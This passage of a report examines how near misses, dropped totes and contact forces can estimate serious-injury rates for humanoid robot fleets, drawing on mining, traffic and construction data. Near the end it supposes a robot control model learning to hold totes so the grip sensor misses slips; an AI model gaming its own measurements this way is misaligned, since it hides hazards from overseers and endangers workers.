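These figures rule out only the broadest form of the triangle, in which all minor injuries predict all deaths. Reducing back sprains in warehouses would not prevent the many deaths from road crashes, homicides and overdoses. A narrower claim, that minor events predict severe ones of the same kind at the same workplace, could still be true.

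### Near misses and deaths in mines

The best test of the narrower claim comes from mining, because American mines must report certain dangerous events even when nobody gets hurt. In *Heinrich Revisited*, Moore, Yorio and colleagues (2020) followed 27,466 mines from 2000 to 2012 and estimated how much each additional incident in one year raised a mine's chance of a death the next year.

| One more of these in a year | Chance of a death next year | After allowing for hours worked |
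|---|---|---|
| Near miss | 1.08 times | 1.02 times |
| Injury without lost or restricted days | 1.19 times | 1.01 times (not significant) |
| Injury with lost or restricted days | 1.10 times | 1.01 times (not significant) |
| Permanently disabling injury | 6.63 times | 1.37 times |

Most of the apparent effect disappears after adjusting for hours worked, since larger mines have more accidents of every kind. Moore and colleagues treat the adjusted figures as a lower bound, because hours worked may also influence the number of minor incidents. But the adjusted figures are the relevant ones for a robot fleet, whose target is a rate per hour.

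Total time lost to injuries predicted deaths better than the number of injuries did. Mines that lost more than 100 working days in a year were 2.7 times as likely to have a death the next year as mines that lost none, after adjusting for hours worked. An operator that wants an early warning should therefore record how long each injured person was off work, as well as the number of injuries.

Near misses and deaths in mines had very different causes. Roof falls made up 73% of the near misses but only 9% of the deaths. Powered vehicles and conveyors caused 29% of the deaths and 0.4% of the near misses. Handling materials caused almost half of the permanently disabling injuries but was not among the ten leading causes of death. Yorio and Moore note in their review that earlier research is divided on whether minor and severe accidents share causes, and the mining data suggest that this depends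 on the hazard.

### When a precursor is valid

A precursor can serve as a proxy for severe harm if it lies on the same causal path, the proportion of precursors that lead to severe harm is known, and that proportion stays the same when the robot or its surroundings change.

A tote that falls beside a crouching packer and one that breaks her wrist fall in the same way and may land only a few centimetres apart, so the near miss is evidence about the injury. But it doesn't help estimate how often a robot will topple onto her. Estimating that requires a precursor specific to robot falls, such as a stumble from which the robot recovers.

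The chance that one precursor ends in severe harm is its conversion probability:

severe harm rate = precursor rate × conversion probability

Suppose the fleet runs for a quarter, or 1 million robot-hours, and drops 200 totes with somebody in the way. In an earlier trial, 800 such drops caused 7 days-away cases, so the conversion probability is 7 ÷ 800, or 0.875%. The estimate is:

200 per million hours × 0.00875 = 1.75 days-away cases per million robot-hours

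Both terms are uncertain. The relative standard error of a count of n events is about 1 ÷ √n, which is 7% for the 200 drops and 38% for the 7 injuries. The errors combine as √(1/200 + 1/7), or 38%. The 95% range for the injury rate is then about 0.8 to 3.7 per million hours. The upper end is just below the human rate of 4 but well above the example target of 1, so the data do not show that the fleet meets that target.

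Counting injuries directly would be less precise. A quarter with 2 days-away cases is compatible with any rate from about 0.2 to 7 per million hours. Counting drops narrows the range because it also uses data from the earlier trial.

Almost all the remaining uncertainty comes from the 7 injuries, so recording ten times as many drops would barely reduce it. If the operator estimated the conversion probability from the same 200 drops, the precursor would add no information, because the number of drops would cancel out and leave injuries divided by hours. The conversion probability has to come from other data, such as earlier use or tests in which robots drop totes on dummies.

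Deaths are even harder to estimate, because dropped totes kill so rarely that no trial will measure how often a drop is fatal. An engineer would have to take a ratio of deaths to injuries from national statistics, as in the earlier estimate of one death in 84 years, and assume that it applies to dropped totes.

A software update can also change the conversion probability. Suppose 180 of the 200 drops involve light totes, which cause a days-away case 0.3% of the time, and 20 involve heavy ones, which cause one 6% of the time. An update then prevents 90% of the light drops and none of the heavy ones. Drops fall 81%, from 200 to 38, but injuries fall only 28%, from 1.74 to 1.25 a quarter. An operator still using a conversion probability of 0.875% would estimate 0.33 injuries a quarter, about a quarter of the true figure.

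Counting heavy drops separately would avoid this error. Although Manuele criticizes Heinrich, he accepts that frequent accidents may predict severe ones when a high-energy source is present, such as powered vehicles or electricity. For a humanoid, the comparable sources are a heavy load, a fast movement or the robot's own falling weight.

### Extreme value theory

A count of near misses doesn't show how close each one came to causing an injury. Extreme value theory uses that information to estimate the likelihood of events more extreme than any on record. Engineers have long used it to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of river levels.

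Traffic researchers apply extreme value theory to the time between one car leaving a spot and another reaching it. A gap of zero is a collision, so they can fit a curve to the shortest gaps and estimate how often the gap would reach zero. In 2006 Praveen Songchitruksa and Andrew Tarko tried this with video of junctions in Indiana. Their estimates showed a promising relationship with the junctions' crash records, and they judged that several weeks of video would be enough for a usable estimate. However, the method estimated crashes of any severity. Estimating deaths would take a further step, because the gap does not show how fast the cars were going.

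For a robot, the measurement could be contact force. The theory says that above a high enough threshold u, the sizes of independent events from one stable process follow a known family of curves:

chance that a contact above u also exceeds x = (1 + ξ(x − u) ÷ σ)^(−1/ξ)

The scale σ describes how far contacts typically exceed the threshold, and the shape ξ describes how quickly the chance of a harder contact falls off. When ξ is zero, the formula becomes e^(−(x − u)/σ). Very hard contacts are more common than in this case when ξ is positive, and force has a maximum when ξ is negative.

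Suppose the fleet's sensors record 1,000 contacts a year above 200 newtons, these contacts exceed 200 newtons by an average of 60, and serious injury starts at 800 newtons. From one year's data, an engineer can estimate the shape parameter of the distribution of forces above 200 newtons to within about 0.06.

| Shape ξ | Contacts above 800 newtons |
|---|---|
| −0.06 | One in 1,100 years |
| 0 | One in 22 years |
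| 0.06 | One in 4 years |

A year of data therefore leaves the rate of serious contacts uncertain by a factor of about 300. The range is much narrower for forces near those on record. At 400 newtons, the same three shapes give between 31 and 40 contacts a year. The theory is more useful for estimating the rate of slightly worse events than for estimating the rate of broken ribs from records of bumps.

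Extrapolating from mild contacts also assumes that severe ones come from the same process. A year of bumps from robots with working speed limiters contains no information about a robot whose limiter has failed. A robot falling onto a packer is also a different event from one bumping into her, so the force of a fall could exceed 800 newtons even if the curve predicts such contacts only once in a thousand years on average.

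### Precursors for humanoids

Existing injury records cannot supply a ratio for robots, because the Ohio claims that Suresh and colleagues studied include only one death.

In *Toward Machine Risk Perception*, Wen (2026) looked for precursors specific to humanoids in 126 events from research papers, industrial reports and online videos, and identified 241, such as a slipping foot or a shaky grip. Eighteen of the events were falls onto a person and 11 were dropped objects. Balance problems made up 29% of the precursors and grip problems 23%. In about 73% of the events, two or more precursors overlapped within 0.5 to 1.5 seconds. That may be enough time for a robot to stop walking, but not to kneel if kneeling takes three seconds.

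Wen then turns precursors into a probability of an accident:

P = (1 − e^(−cq)) ÷ (1 + e^(−a(m − b)))

Here m is the number of different kinds of precursor in a short period, q is how often they occur, and a, b and c are constants. The probability P is about 0.8 when three kinds occur together. The robot moves more cautiously as P rises.

That 0.8 is not a measured conversion probability, because Wen counted a slip or wobble only if it came before a hazard and so left out every slip from which the robot recovered without trouble. A slip is a useful warning if humanoids slip 100 times for every fall, but almost meaningless if they slip 100,000 times. Wen chose the constants to show that the method is feasible, and leaves tuning for particular robots and tasks to future work.

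The study did check whether two people label the same events the same way. They agreed closely, with a score of 0.86 where 1 is perfect agreement, although one of them was Wen. The warning method has been tested on one simulated fall and never on a real robot. Half the events came from online videos, so the event frequencies partly reflect what people choose to film. The list of precursors is still a sensible starting point for deciding what a fleet should log.

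### When the count becomes a target

Near-miss counts become less informative once somebody benefits from keeping them low. Reported injuries can also mislead. Mendeloff and Gray (2020), in *Measuring Workplace Risks across States*, compared construction in 24 US states from 1996 to 2014, leaving out deaths from violence and most transport accidents. States with lower reported injury rates tended to have higher death rates (correlation −0.37). Georgia's employers reported half as many serious injuries per worker as Wisconsin's, but Georgia's death rate was 2.5 times as high.

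Mendeloff and Gray suspect that employers who discourage reporting are often less committed to safety. They also note that reported injury rates are 30–40% lower in states where injured workers wait seven days for compensation than in states where they wait three. With only 24 states, chance would produce a correlation this strong about one time in 13, so the pattern is only suggestive. An earlier study that Mendeloff led, described in RAND's *States with Low Workplace Nonfatal Injury Rates Have High Fatality Rates* (2012), also found it. He compared the injury reports to hospitals' reports of medical errors, where a higher number often reflects more honest reporting.

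A robot operator could lower its count of minor incidents more easily than a construction firm could. It could raise the force at which a bump counts as a contact, or relabel a fall as a controlled descent. Training could also lower the count without any dishonesty. If the maker penalises a model for every slip that the grip sensor records, the model may learn to hold totes so that the sensor misses slips. The update that prevented only light drops is a more ordinary example, since light drops were the most common and training on the total would tend to reduce them first.

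A limit on near misses would encourage all of this. A regulator could instead cap only injuries and require operators to report and investigate near misses. The maker could also keep some measurements out of training, for example by having an outside body review a random sample of footage from warehouse cameras.

Rebbitt suggests that companies track their own ratios of minor to serious events, and a sudden change in the fleet's ratio would be a useful warning. After the update that prevented light drops, the old conversion probability predicts 1.3 days-away cases a year, while the fleet would have about 5. If the prediction were right, 5 or more cases would occur in only about one year in 90, so the operator could spot the error within a year. The same check on deaths would take decades, so a fall in near misses is not enough reason to relax a limit on deaths.
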